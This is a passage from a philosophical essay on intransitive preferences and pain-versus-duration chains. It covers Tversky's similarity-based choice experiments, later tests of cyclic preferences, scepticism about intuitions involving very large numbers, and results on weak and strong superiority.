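If neither alternative is better by more than ε, the person is indifferent between them. For example, suppose ε is 1 and three cups of coffee have values 0, 0.8 and 1.6 for Ann. She is indifferent between the first and second, and between the second and third, but she prefers the third to the first. So her indifference is not transitive.

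Her strict preferences are transitive, though. If A beats B by more than 1 and B beats C by more than 1, then A beats C by more than 2. A semiorder therefore cannot produce a cycle of strict preferences, so imperceptible differences alone cannot explain the self-torturer's cycle. If he cared only about pain, he could be indifferent between any two neighbouring settings and still prefer 0 to 1,000. His indifference would then be intransitive, but his preferences would not form a cycle.

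The money turns this into a cycle because it breaks every tie in favour of the higher setting. Between 0 and 1,000, the difference in pain is far above the threshold and outweighs the money. The cycle arises only if the threshold applies to pain separately. If Alice first combined pain and money into an overall value and then ignored small differences in that value, her preferences would be an ordinary semiorder.

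Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, calls a rule with a separate threshold a *lexicographic semiorder*. In one of his examples, an employer cares far more about intelligence than about experience. Because test scores are unreliable, he treats two candidates as equally bright unless their IQs differ by more than 3 points. If they do, he hires the brighter one, and otherwise he hires the more experienced one.

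### Choosing by similarity

Carlson revised Quinn's case so that it does not depend on imperceptible steps. In his version, Alice grants that some advances hurt slightly more, but thinks that such a small increase in discomfort cannot outweigh $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore regard this as an instance of *similarity-based decision-making*, which Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied. In Rubinstein's version, a person who compares two combinations of pain and money goes through three stages:

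1. If one combination has less pain and more money, she chooses it.
2. Otherwise, she checks whether the two are similar in pain and whether they are similar in money. If they are similar in only one of these respects, she ignores it and decides by the other.
3. If she still has no answer, she uses some other criterion.

Voorhoeve and Binmore adapt an example from Tversky that shows how this leads to a cycle. An employer has three candidates and treats two scores as similar if they differ by at most 1 point. At the third stage, he chooses the more intelligent candidate.

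| Candidate | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

- *x against y.* Their intelligence is similar and their experience is not, so the employer chooses x, who has more experience.
- *y against z.* For the same reason, he chooses y.
- *x against z.* They differ by 2 points in intelligence and 4 in experience, so neither is similar. The employer goes on to the third stage and chooses z.

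He prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The difference in intelligence between x and z is the sum of the two differences he ignored.

Alice treats pain as the employer treats intelligence. When she compares neighbouring settings, she finds the pain similar and the money different, so she decides by the money without weighing $10,000 against the extra discomfort. But if she thinks in ratios, $9,900,000 and $9,910,000 may look similar too. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest larger payments at the higher settings to avoid this.

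Rachels's chain does not have this problem, because each history lasts a hundred times as long as the one before. Someone who used the procedure would find neighbouring pains similar in intensity but not in duration, so she would judge the longer one worse. The year of agony and the 10⁵⁰ years of very mild pain differ greatly in both respects. If she decided between them by intensity, she would judge the year of agony worse, reversing the order that the individual steps imply.

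Voorhoeve and Binmore do not think choosing by similarity is foolish. Comparing pain with pain and money with money is easier than weighing one against the other, and it rarely leaves people worse off in real situations. A chain of small steps is an exception, because the person ignores the same thing at every step. Here they propose that Alice compare each setting with setting 0 and put a dollar value on the difference. For example, she might need $60,000 at setting 0 to be as well off as at setting 11, but be willing to pay up to $50,000 to stay at 0 instead of moving to setting 749. Setting 11 is then better than 749. She takes the settings in an order that keeps successive ones far apart, so that she does not go back to choosing by similarity.

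This method gives every setting a single number, so it produces a transitive ranking whatever Alice answers. The ranking's transitivity is therefore no evidence that her original preferences were mistaken. Voorhoeve and Binmore recommend more informative checks, in which Alice repeats the exercise with a different baseline, such as setting 1,000, and compares distant settings directly. If all these rankings agree with one another but not with her comparisons of neighbouring settings, she has some reason to distrust those comparisons. If the rankings disagree with one another, she has to decide which judgements she trusts more.

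### Do people have cyclic preferences?

Tversky tested whether real people choose in this way. In his first experiment, they chose between gambles that paid a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

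Tversky printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances only as black sectors on a disc, so that small differences in probability would be easy to ignore. From 18 Harvard students, he picked eight whose choices in a preliminary session suggested a cycle. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. Tversky counted a student as preferring the gamble he chose more than half the time, and by this definition six of the eight had cyclic preferences. One student chose the larger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose a over e only 15 per cent of the time. Another explained that he went by the prize if the gambles differed little and by the probability if they differed a lot. The student did not think this would make his preferences intransitive, but he was not sure.

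The size of the steps also mattered. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern Tversky was looking for with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the differences in probability between neighbouring gambles. The similarity explanation predicts this, since larger differences are harder to ignore.

In his second experiment, he gave 36 students pairs of imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He selected 15 of the students and estimated how large a difference in ability each needed before choosing by ability. He then created new applicants to fit these thresholds. About 31 per cent of the trios of applicants produced cyclic choices. A transitive model that allowed for random variation predicted 20 per cent, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30 per cent.

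None of these students realized that their preferences were intransitive. Tversky reports only one student who thought he had made a mistake, and that student went on to call the rule behind his choices "a reasonable way to make choices". Voorhoeve and Binmore nevertheless write that this reaction was typical of Tversky's subjects, which would support their view that people revise such preferences once they see the consequences.

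Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a cycle in someone's majority choices does not show that the person ever had cyclic preferences. They describe a professor who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she is teaching. She teaches next to the alumni centre on Mondays, next to the library on Wednesdays and near the coffee shop on Fridays. As a result, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. But on any given day she ranks the three places by distance, which is transitive.

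To rule out changing preferences of this kind, they use a stricter test. If someone has a transitive ranking at every moment, however often it changes, the probabilities of her choices must satisfy the *triangle inequality*:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The professor's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another professor might pick A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. His majority choices look transitive, but his sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which no mixture of transitive rankings could produce.

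Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of Tversky's eight students violated the inequality, but only one by more than chance could easily explain. They then ran an experiment with 18 students whom they had not selected in advance. It used Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a second set of cash gambles, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Each student chose between each pair of gambles in a set 20 times. One student violated the inequality significantly in both cash sets. These were the only significant results in 54 tests, and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about that many.

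Other work casts doubt on Tversky's explanation. Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people showed the cycles predicted by the priority heuristic, a more recent relative of the lexicographic semiorder. In a later article, *Risky decision making*, Birnbaum and colleagues (2016) judged the earlier evidence for systematic cycles to be indecisive. But passing the triangle test does not prove that someone's preferences are transitive because, as Regenwetter and colleagues admit, a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data.

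### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use the speed of choices to separate preferences from noise. People who are close to indifferent usually take longer to choose and are more likely to choose against their real preference, so slow choices are more likely to be errors. They infer that someone really prefers A to B only if, for every time limit, she chose A at least as often as B within that limit. If the preferences inferred this way form a cycle, no transitive model in the broad class they consider can explain the data.

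Two participants in one of their datasets show the difference response times make. The lotteries included a 41 per cent chance of $400, a 38 per cent chance of $425 and a 35 per cent chance of $450. One participant chose the first over the second 65 per cent of the time, the second over the third 90 per cent of the time, and the third over the first 60 per cent of the time. His response times met the condition for all three pairs, so the method classified his preferences as cyclic. Another participant's majority choices also formed a cycle that depended on a 60 per cent majority, but her response times for that pair did not meet the condition, so her cycle may have been noise.

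An earlier version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), gives the overall results for two datasets collected by other researchers. In the first, 60 people made 960 choices each, and in the second, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. Of the loops for which the method revealed every preference, 19 per cent were cyclic in the first dataset and 14 per cent in the second.

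Alós-Ferrer and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they say that their approach settles the debate. Their theorem is about a person's true choice probabilities and response times, but the second dataset contains only 20 choices per pair. A 60 per cent majority is then 12 choices out of 20, and a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. Some of the cycles in these percentages are therefore probably due to chance, although the results are the best evidence so far that some people have cyclic preferences.

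Like Tversky, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that small steps matter. In the most common cycles, people accepted a series of small trade-offs one at a time but reversed their preference when they faced the total. But their example runs in the opposite direction from Tversky's. Tversky's students chose by the prize when the steps were small and by the probability when they were large. In the newer example, people repeatedly give up a little of the prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accept a much lower chance for a much larger prize. A rule that probability always matters most cannot explain both patterns.

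### From gambles to long pains

All these experiments used small sums of money or imaginary applicants, and none asked people to compare long pains. They make it more credible that someone could sincerely hold all the judgements in Rachels's chain, but they do not show whether those judgements are true. We have no independent standard for comparing pains, as we do for Tversky's gambles when someone cares only about average winnings. By that standard, a student who chooses a over b gives up 12 cents on average, while one who chooses e over a gains 37 cents, so the choices between neighbours are the mistakes.

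The participants also differ from Rachels because they did not notice their cycles, while he knows that his judgements conflict with transitivity and keeps them after long reflection. He may still be wrong, but not simply because he fails to notice where his choices lead.

It is also unclear whether the similarity explanation discredits the individual steps in his chain. Suppose someone ignores a reduction in intensity from 100 to 96 and judges a hundred years of the milder pain worse than one year of the stronger one. If she had multiplied intensity by duration, she would have got 9,600 for the milder pain and 100 for the stronger one, and reached the same verdict. Ignoring a difference leads to a mistake only if the difference is large enough to change the answer. On the asymptote view, it sometimes is, but the two sides disagree about this.

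The similarity explanation does not fit Rachels's three headaches, because any two of them differ greatly in both intensity and duration. Someone who followed the three-stage procedure would therefore ignore neither difference and would reach the third stage in every comparison. If her criterion at that stage were transitive, her preferences would not form a cycle.

Tversky also describes a more general kind of comparison, the *additive difference model*, which can explain the headaches. A person using it compares two alternatives one dimension at a time, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results without leaving any out. Tversky proved that with three or more dimensions, such preferences are always transitive only if, in every dimension, the importance of a difference is proportional to its size. With two dimensions, the same function must determine the importance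 of a difference in both, apart from a change of units.

For example, suppose the three headaches have intensities of 9, 5 and 1. Suppose also that each doubling of duration counts one point against the longer headache, and that a drop in intensity gives it points in its favour equal to the square of the drop, divided by 8.

| Comparison | Points for duration | Drop in intensity | Points for intensity | Worse headache |
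|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes and 40 minutes | 3 | 4 | 2 | 40 minutes |
| 40 minutes and 6 hours | 3.2 | 4 | 2 | 6 hours |
| 5 minutes and 6 hours | 6.2 | 8 | 8 | 5 minutes |

The cycle arises because doubling a drop in intensity quadruples its weight, whereas the points for duration simply add up. A person who compared headaches this way would take every difference into account, so no one could change her mind by pointing out a difference she had missed.

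## Can judgements about millions of years be trusted?

Critics object that nobody can imagine how long the last pain in most chains lasts. Rachels's chain of nine headaches, however, fits into a single day.

If a chain has k levels of intensity and each pain lasts r times as long as the one before, the last pain lasts rᵏ⁻¹ times as long as the first. If the first pain were a hundred times as intense as the last and every step cut the intensity by the same percentage, that percentage would be the one shown in the table's final column.

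| Levels | Growth per step | First pain lasts | Last pain lasts | Cut per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | × 2 | 5 minutes | about 21 hours | 44% |
| 13 | × 2 | 2 years | 8,192 years | 32% |
| 26 | × 2 | 1 year | 33,554,432 years | 17% |
| 26 | × 100 | 1 year | 10⁵⁰ years | 17% |
| 1,000 | × 2 | 1 year | about 5 × 10³⁰⁰ years | 0.5% |

Adding levels makes each step easier to accept, because the pain drops by less, but it makes the endpoint comparison harder to imagine. Starting with a shorter agony keeps the durations shorter. Twenty-five doublings turn one minute into about 64 years, but one second into only about 388 days. However, it is much less obvious that a second of agony is worse than a year with a hangnail.

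### The case against the endpoint judgement

McTaggart is an early example of a philosopher who sided with the long, faint life in such a comparison. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, explains that McTaggart imagined a human life lasting a million years and still thought an oyster-like life would be better if it went on long enough, and a million times better if it went on longer still. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, counts McTaggart among the "Large Number Sceptics", who discount intuitions like the endpoint judgement because we cannot properly imagine the numbers involved.

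Broome is another sceptic. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), he wrote that even the best philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people and should not expect their intuitions about such numbers to be true. A sceptic can still be sure that seven billion hangnails are worse than a hundred thousand, since more pain is worse if nothing else changes. The doubt is about cases where one side has more pain and the other has worse pain, because we then have to weigh numbers against intensity.

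In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) doubts that we can trust our judgements about Temkin's chain, which runs from two years of torture to 32 million years of a hangnail. He thinks we make two mistakes that bias us towards the hangnail. We overestimate how bad the torture is because two years are a large part of an ordinary life, though they are the same share of 32 million years as 2.6 minutes are of an eighty-year life. We also underestimate how bad the hangnail is, because it is hard to imagine having one for even a few years.

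Norcross then asks whether the torture would still seem worse if it came for ten seconds every five years, and answers that it clearly would not. Over 32 million years, those bursts add up to about two years of torture, as much as in Temkin's version. Someone who keeps the endpoint judgement could reply that two unbroken years of torture are worse than the same amount scattered over millions of years. That is plausible, but it makes the judgement depend on how the pain is spread over time as well as on its amount.

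Huemer (2008) defends the Repugnant Conclusion in *In Defence of Repugnance*, where he argues that people also misjudge how small quantities build up. He cites a 1978 study in which people were more willing to use seat belts after hearing the lifetime risk of injury than after hearing the risk per trip. His other example is a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times. He says most people would guess that the result is less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles. A chain of doublings grows in the same way, so someone can agree to each step without realizing how far the steps lead.

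Huemer also finds that the endpoint judgement about pleasure depends on how long the ecstasy lasts. Rachels thinks that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as fifty years of ecstasy, but a thousand years of mild pleasure seems better than one second of ecstasy. Huemer thinks this is because we can appreciate a thousand years, but not the length of time needed to outweigh fifty years of ecstasy.

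Another of his explanations works for pleasure but not for pain. When we imagine a life of uniform mild pleasure, we may imagine being bored, and so rate the life too low. If we also imagined being bored during millions of years with a hangnail, we would rate that life too low as well. That would make the year of agony look better by comparison, so this mistake cannot explain why people prefer the hangnail.

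These arguments give reasons to distrust the endpoint judgement, but they do not show that the opposite judgement is true. Norcross and Huemer need transitivity and the adjacent steps, or some other argument about value, to show that.

### Judging from smaller numbers

Pummer replies that we can work out what we would think if we could imagine such numbers. He compares two years of torture with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 years' worth of minute-long hangnail pains, and remains just as confident that the torture is worse. He argues that if some larger number would change his mind, his confidence should fall as the numbers approach it. He thinks the test might extend to tens of thousands of years' worth, since football fans arguably have a feel for how many people fill a stadium, and we can imagine each of them having hangnail pains for a year.

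Confidence probably wouldn't fall so early. Most people are equally sure that a lorry is heavier than 4, 8 or 128 grains of sand, yet enough sand would outweigh the lorry. Pummer allows that a week of hangnail pain might seem worse than one second of torture. If that rate held for longer periods, about 1.2 million years of hangnails would match two years of torture. The largest number on his list, 128 years, is about a ten-thousandth of that, so we should expect no loss of confidence by then even if hangnails do eventually outweigh torture.

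His reply to this kind of calculation is more persuasive. He says many people accept the rate for a few seconds of torture but lose confidence once it lasts days, hours or even minutes. The same rate would match ten minutes of torture with about eleven years of hangnails. Both periods are short enough to imagine, so someone who still finds the torture worse is not simply failing to grasp a large number.

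Pummer's hangnails, however, belong to many people, each of whom has one for a minute, whereas in Rachels's chain one person has all the pain. Someone could think that a minute's discomfort for each of any number of people never outweighs one person's torture, but that millions of years of discomfort for one person would.

Kraut instead answers McTaggart by appealing to experience. He knows what a mildly pleasant taste is like, and judges that a life containing nothing else, even one lasting thousands of years, would be worse than a good human life of normal length. In the same way, he says, a student who writes many C papers is not as good as one who writes fewer A papers. But we can know from experience what a mild pleasure is like without knowing how much thousands of years of it would be worth. Kraut's human life also contains love, knowledge and virtue, whereas the histories in Rachels's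 chain differ only in pain.

### Are the later steps any easier to judge?

If we cannot grasp 10⁵⁰ years, we cannot grasp 10⁴⁶ or 10⁴⁸ years either, but Rachels asks us to compare pains of those lengths in the step from X to Y. Twenty-three of his twenty-five adjacent steps involve a pain that lasts at least a million years. The principle that more pain is worse does not settle these comparisons, because the longer pain is always milder.

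We can compare the pains one part at a time, without imagining more than a century. Suppose one year of the stronger pain is less bad than a hundred years of the milder one. If we replace every year of the stronger pain with a hundred years of the milder one, we make every part worse, so we seem to make the whole worse. This reasoning works for any number of years.

But the same reasoning applies to the endpoints, much as in the argument about three-second parts that Rachels rejected. If a week of a hangnail is worse than a second of torture, then about 1.2 million years of a hangnail are worse than two years of torture.

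A defender of the reversal who uses this reasoning to support the later steps therefore has to deny that a week of a hangnail, or even a much longer hangnail, is worse than a second of torture, roughly as Rachels does. If she rejects the reasoning, she has to judge the later steps by intuition, even though their durations are as hard to imagine as the last one.

The sceptics face a similar problem. If they dismiss intuitions about millions of years, they cannot rely on them at the later steps to show that the hangnail is worse. They need a theory that supports those steps, and Broome's own later work on asymptotes shows that some transitive rankings do not support them.

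### Experiments on duration and number

In the 1990s, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues found that people's ratings of a past painful episode depended mainly on its worst and final moments and hardly at all on its length, an effect called *duration neglect*. In one experiment, people held a hand in painfully cold water, and most preferred to repeat the longer of two trials because it ended with extra time in slightly less cold water.

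Someone who neglected duration when judging Rachels's histories would underestimate how bad the last one is. But if she ignored duration completely, she would also reject every adjacent step, since each pain is milder than the one before. Duration neglect can explain the reversal only if people neglect duration more in the endpoint comparison than in the adjacent steps. The experiments also concern memories of pains that lasted minutes, whereas someone considering Rachels's chain is told how long each pain lasts.

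Studies of *maximal endurable time* find that some people judge a poor state of health acceptable for a limited time, but think that more years in that state would be worse than fewer. This counts somewhat against the idea that the badness of a long pain levels off, since for these people additional time does not simply matter less and less. But the studies concern serious health problems over years or decades, and people may be thinking of exhaustion or of becoming a burden on their families. Rachels's examples exclude such effects, so the findings are little evidence about a hangnail that never gets harder to bear.

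Other studies find that people often donate no more to help a large group than to help a small one with the same problem, and sometimes donate less. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* points out that these studies compare different amounts of the same harm, which limits what they tell us about comparisons between mild discomfort and extreme suffering. But people who overlook numbers in the simpler comparison may well overlook them in the harder one. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, considers evidence of this kind, including people's declining sensitivity to the number of lives lost or saved, and finds the case for scepticism unconvincing.

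*Balancing small against large burdens* (Voorhoeve, 2018) reviews four surveys that come closer to the endpoint comparison. Three of them can be used to estimate how many people think that enough medium-sized harms can outweigh a large harm, but that no number of small harms can.

| Survey | People asked | Large harm | Harm that can outweigh it | Harm that cannot | Share with this view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
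| Ubel and colleagues, 1996 | 42 university students | Ten deaths | Benign brain tumours that cause debilitating headaches | Cysts that cause minor pain | 35.7% |
| Damschroder and colleagues, 2007 | 827 people chosen to represent the US population | Ten cases of quadriplegia | Paraplegia | Paralysis of one foot | 19.5% |
| Cowell and colleagues, 2015 | 642 British and Norwegian students | One poor person missing out on a large gain in income | Not specified | A loss of £1 for each rich person | 33.0% |

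Voorhoeve estimated the first two percentages from the published results. In the second survey, 40 per cent of people said they would always cure ten quadriplegics rather than up to a million people with a paralysed foot. Only 7 per cent said the same when the alternative was to cure up to a million paraplegics. Those who refused to help the million were then asked about larger numbers, and 59 per cent said no number of people in the world would change their minds. In the third survey, Voorhoeve counted people who accepted the £1 losses however many rich people there were, but did not always give priority to the worst off.

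Voorhoeve concludes that at least a substantial minority holds this view, but he warns that the surveys gave people little time to think and that inconsistent answers were common. He considers two explanations. People may have a faulty sense of how much large numbers matter, which would undermine their judgements, or they may sympathize with the person who has the most to lose, which might justify those judgements. He finds the first explanation plausible but says it does not yet have empirical support. The second does not apply to Rachels's chain, because the same person would suffer either the agony or the mild pain.

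If felt duration grows more slowly than actual duration, that could produce the endpoint judgement, but it would also affect judgements about the later steps. Suppose one year has a felt weight of 1, and each doubling adds 1. Then 10⁵⁰ years have a felt weight of only about 167, so a year of agony would seem worse than 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain if the agony were more than 167 times as intense. But the increase from 10⁴⁸ to 10⁵⁰ years would add only 4 per cent to the felt weight, and a small drop in intensity could cancel that out.

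So if people find the last step as convincing as the first, they are probably not judging the last step by a felt sense of duration. They may instead notice that one pain lasts a hundred times as long as the other, as they would if they chose by similarity. This would explain how someone could underestimate 10⁵⁰ years in the endpoint comparison but not in the last step. None of these experiments tests that explanation with durations beyond a human lifetime.

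### Chains that are short enough to imagine

In reply to the worry about 32 million years, Temkin says the chain might need only twelve steps. He compares pain to colour, where twelve small but noticeable steps lead from red to violet. Twelve doublings turn two years into 8,192. Norcross does not trust his intuitions about 8,192 years either, and he rejects the comparison with colour. Yellow is not better or worse than yellowish green, so the comparison cannot show whether a drop in pain is small enough for a doubled duration to outweigh it. Nor are the drops small if torture is a hundred times as intense as a hangnail, since each of the twelve steps then cuts the pain by about a third.

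Rachels's one-day chain is a better reply, because it contains no large numbers. The migraine sufferers who preferred the chain's last headache to its first could imagine both. Jacobsson (2019) makes a similar point about populations in his bachelor's thesis, *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases*. He suggests that Broome would struggle to explain away versions of the Repugnant Conclusion with smaller numbers. He also discusses Johan Gustafsson's proposal that extreme trade-offs, rather than large numbers, make our intuitions unreliable. Jacobsson objects that Gustafsson would still have to explain why people's judgements about these cases are so systematic.

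The part-by-part argument does not undermine the one-day chain either. If a day of mild headache is divided evenly among the seconds of the migraine, each second is matched with less than five minutes of headache. Someone can think that a week with a hangnail is worse than a second of torture without thinking the same of five minutes of a mild headache.

The one-day chain is weak because it has only eight steps, so each drop in pain has to be large. Suppose a headache's badness is its intensity times its duration. Eight doublings make the last headache 256 times as long as the first. If the migraine is more than 256 times as intense as the mild headache, the migraine is worse, as the sufferers judged. But then at least one of the eight steps is a change for the better, so there is no reversal.

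## If transitivity holds, where does the chain break?

If "better than" is transitive and the last history in a chain is better than the first, at least one adjacent step fails, however convincing it looks. Many people hold the stronger view that a year of agony is worse than a hangnail of *any* duration. If they are right, and "worse than" is transitive and complete, then somewhere between agony and the hangnail are two neighbouring intensities that feel almost the same, yet enough time at the higher one is worse than any amount of time at the lower one.

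### Weak and strong superiority

The proof comes from *Millian Superiorities*, by the philosophers Arrhenius and Rabinowicz. The title refers to John Stuart Mill, who held that some pleasures are superior in quality to others. The paper distinguishes two kinds of superiority, and both apply to bad things if we replace "better" with "worse". For examples with goods, *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015) quotes the philosophers James Griffin and W. D. Ross.

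| Relation | Definition for pains | Example with pains | Example with goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is weakly superior to Y | Some number of units of X is worse than any number of units of Y | A year of torture is worse than any duration of a hangnail, but one second of torture is not | Griffin: fifty years at a very high level of wellbeing outrank any number of years barely worth living |
| X is strongly superior to Y | A single unit of X is worse than any number of units of Y | Even one second of torture is worse than any duration of a hangnail | Ross: no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue |

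Strong superiority implies weak superiority, but not vice versa. With durations, which one applies depends on the unit. The pain example in the first row shows only weak superiority if the unit is a second, but strong superiority if the unit is a year.

### Why some step must break

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first item in a finite series is weakly superior to the last, some item is weakly superior to its immediate successor. An example with three pains, severe, middling and mild, is enough to show why. Suppose that two years of the severe pain are worse than any duration of the mild one. Either some duration of the middling pain is at least as bad as those two years, or none is.

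1. The two years are worse than any duration of the middling pain. Then the severe pain is weakly superior to the middling one.
2. The two years are not worse than some duration of the middling pain, say 500 years. By completeness, the 500 years are at least as bad as the two years. By transitivity, they are worse than any duration of the mild pain. Then the middling pain is weakly superior to the mild one.

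For a longer chain, we can treat the second intensity as the middling pain. Either the first intensity is weakly superior to the second, or the second is weakly superior to the last. If the second is weakly superior to the last, we can drop the first and repeat the argument with the shorter chain. If we reach the final two intensities without finding weak superiority at an earlier step, it holds between those two.

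Even without completeness, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz can prove that if no duration of the last pain is worse than some particular duration of the first, the same is true of some pair of neighbouring pains in the sequence. This is enough to contradict Pummer's Tradeoffs.

### How drastic is the break?

The philosopher Jesper Ryberg argued that if the first item in a series is strongly superior to the last, some item must be strongly superior to the next. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz trace this belief to the assumption that a superior thing must be infinitely better. An infinite difference between the ends would require an infinite drop somewhere along the series. But if agony were infinitely bad, it would be hard to explain how two years of it could be worse than one.

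They give a counterexample in which every value is finite. In a version with pains, each further year of a pain adds half as much badness as the year before.

| Pain | One year | Two years | Three years | Never reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Middling | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Mild | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One year of the severe pain (5) is worse than any duration of the mild pain (at most 4). But three years of the middling pain are worse than one year of the severe pain, and three years of the mild pain are worse than one year of the middling pain. With a year as the unit, the severe pain is therefore strongly superior to the mild one, but each step between them shows only weak superiority. Two years of the severe pain (7.5) are worse than any duration of the middling pain, and two years of the middling pain (4.5) are worse than any duration of the mild pain.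 The Center for Reducing Suffering's *lexical views without abrupt breaks* uses the same result to answer critics who think that, if extreme suffering is worse than any amount of mild suffering, then at some step in the chain one instance of the worse suffering must be worse than any amount of the next mildest.

A drawback of this answer is that the counterexample violates a principle that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call Independence. Applied to pains, the principle implies that if we replace part of a history with something at least as bad, the whole is at least as bad as before. Anyone who compares long pains one part at a time relies on Independence. In the table, three years of the middling pain are worse than one year of the severe pain. But if we replace each of two years of severe pain with three years of middling pain, the badness falls from 7.5 to less than 6.

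Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, proves that even a weak form of Independence removes the difference between weak and strong superiority. Suppose that one year of a pain is no worse than a hundred years of a milder one. Take two years of the stronger pain and replace each year, one at a time, with a hundred years of the milder pain. By Independence, neither replacement makes things better, so two years of the stronger pain are no worse than two hundred years of the milder one. The same reasoning applies to any number of years. So if one year of the stronger pain is no worse than some duration of the milder pain, any number of years of the stronger pain is also no worse than some longer duration of the milder one.

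If a year of agony is worse than a hangnail of any duration, then Independence, with a second as the unit, implies that at some step in Rachels's chain *one second* of a pain is worse than any number of years of a pain that is only slightly milder. Cato notes that Griffin wanted to avoid this kind of result. Griffin thought that enough of a superior good could outrank any amount of an inferior one, that small amounts could not, and that values add up. An earlier proof by Karsten Klint Jensen showed that these claims are incompatible.

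### A limit on duration or a jump in intensity

Pummer describes two ways in which a slightly milder pain could fail to be worse, however long it lasts. In the first, *Limited Sensitivity to Duration*, extra time makes a pain worse by amounts that shrink towards nothing. Once two pains are long enough, the difference in their duration can make one only very slightly worse than the other, and a slight difference in intensity can outweigh that. The table of three pains works like this, and so does the formula i · t / (1 + t), which illustrated Broome's asymptote.

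Pummer finds this very implausible. He thinks that making a pain vastly longer would make it vastly worse, however long it already is. He supports this with an example he credits to the philosopher Caspar Hare. In Deal 1, you eat a candy bar and then die. In Deal 2, you die at once. The other two deals depend on the toss of a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Deal 3 | Immediate death | n years of pain at intensity X, then death |
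| Deal 4 | A candy bar, then death | m × n years of the same pain, then death |

Deal 1 is better than Deal 2 because the candy bar is worth having. But the candy bar does not seem worth an even chance of a vastly longer pain. Pummer finds it virtually undeniable that for any pain intensity X, from that of a hangnail upwards, and any number of years n, some m is large enough to make Deal 3 better than Deal 4.

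Limited Sensitivity to Duration conflicts with this. Under the formula, 9,999 years at intensity 100 have a badness of 99.99, and no amount of extra time can add more than 0.01. Suppose the candy bar is worth 0.02 on the same scale. Compared with Deal 3, Deal 4 then gains 0.02 if the coin lands heads and loses less than 0.01 if it lands tails, so it is better on average, even if the pain lasts a billion times longer.

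Other formulas have the same problem. Suppose we give every history a number for its badness and value a gamble by averaging over its outcomes. If no hangnail, however long, is as bad as a year of agony, then a hangnail's badness keeps growing with its length but stays below that of the year of agony. Past some length, all further time together adds less badness than the candy bar is worth. From then on, Deal 4 is better than Deal 3 for hangnails, whatever m is. Broome's change of scale, on which every year at intensity 100 counts the same, does not help, because the badness of milder pains still has an upper limit.

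Pummer counts the four deals against any view that limits badness in this way, not only Limited Sensitivity to Duration. The endpoint judgement limits how bad hangnails can be, so the deals count against it too. Someone who values gambles by such averages and accepts Hare's example for hangnails must conclude that a long enough hangnail is worse than a year of agony. She might reply that the example also depends on durations nobody can imagine, but it only requires her to compare more of a pain with less of the same pain plus a candy bar, which is easier than comparing a long mild pain with a short terrible one.

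The other possibility is *Unlimited Sensitivity to Intensity*, on which a slight difference in intensity can outweigh any difference in duration. For example, suppose we compare histories first by their total pain above intensity 50, and by their remaining pain only if those totals are equal. Below the threshold, badness can grow without limit, so this rule agrees with Hare about hangnails. Enough time can also outweigh a small reduction in intensity at every step except the one that crosses the threshold, where a second at intensity 51 is worse than a billion years at 50. Pummer objects that this is a kind of "fanaticism" about slight differences in intensity.

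On the threshold rule, the chain always breaks between the same two intensities, but with a limit on duration, where it breaks depends on how long the pain has already lasted.

### Three things called discontinuity

Griffin used the word "discontinuity" for weak superiority, in which enough of one good outranks any amount of another. In mathematics, an ordering is continuous if, whenever x ranks above y, everything close enough to x ranks above everything close enough to y. Broome points out that an ordering can be discontinuous in Griffin's sense but continuous in the mathematical one.

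The threshold rule is a *lexical ordering*. It works like a dictionary, where the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same. Lexical orderings of this kind are discontinuous, which means that a tiny change to one history can move it past a huge number of others. On the threshold rule, ten years at intensity 50.01 are worse than a billion years at 50, but if the intensity of the ten years falls by 0.01, they become far better than the billion years. Under the formula, the same change lowers the badness of the ten years from 45.46 to 45.45. The philosopher John Rawls, who introduced the idea of a lexical ordering, thought that it could not be strictly correct, and Broome attributes this to the implausibility of such jumps.

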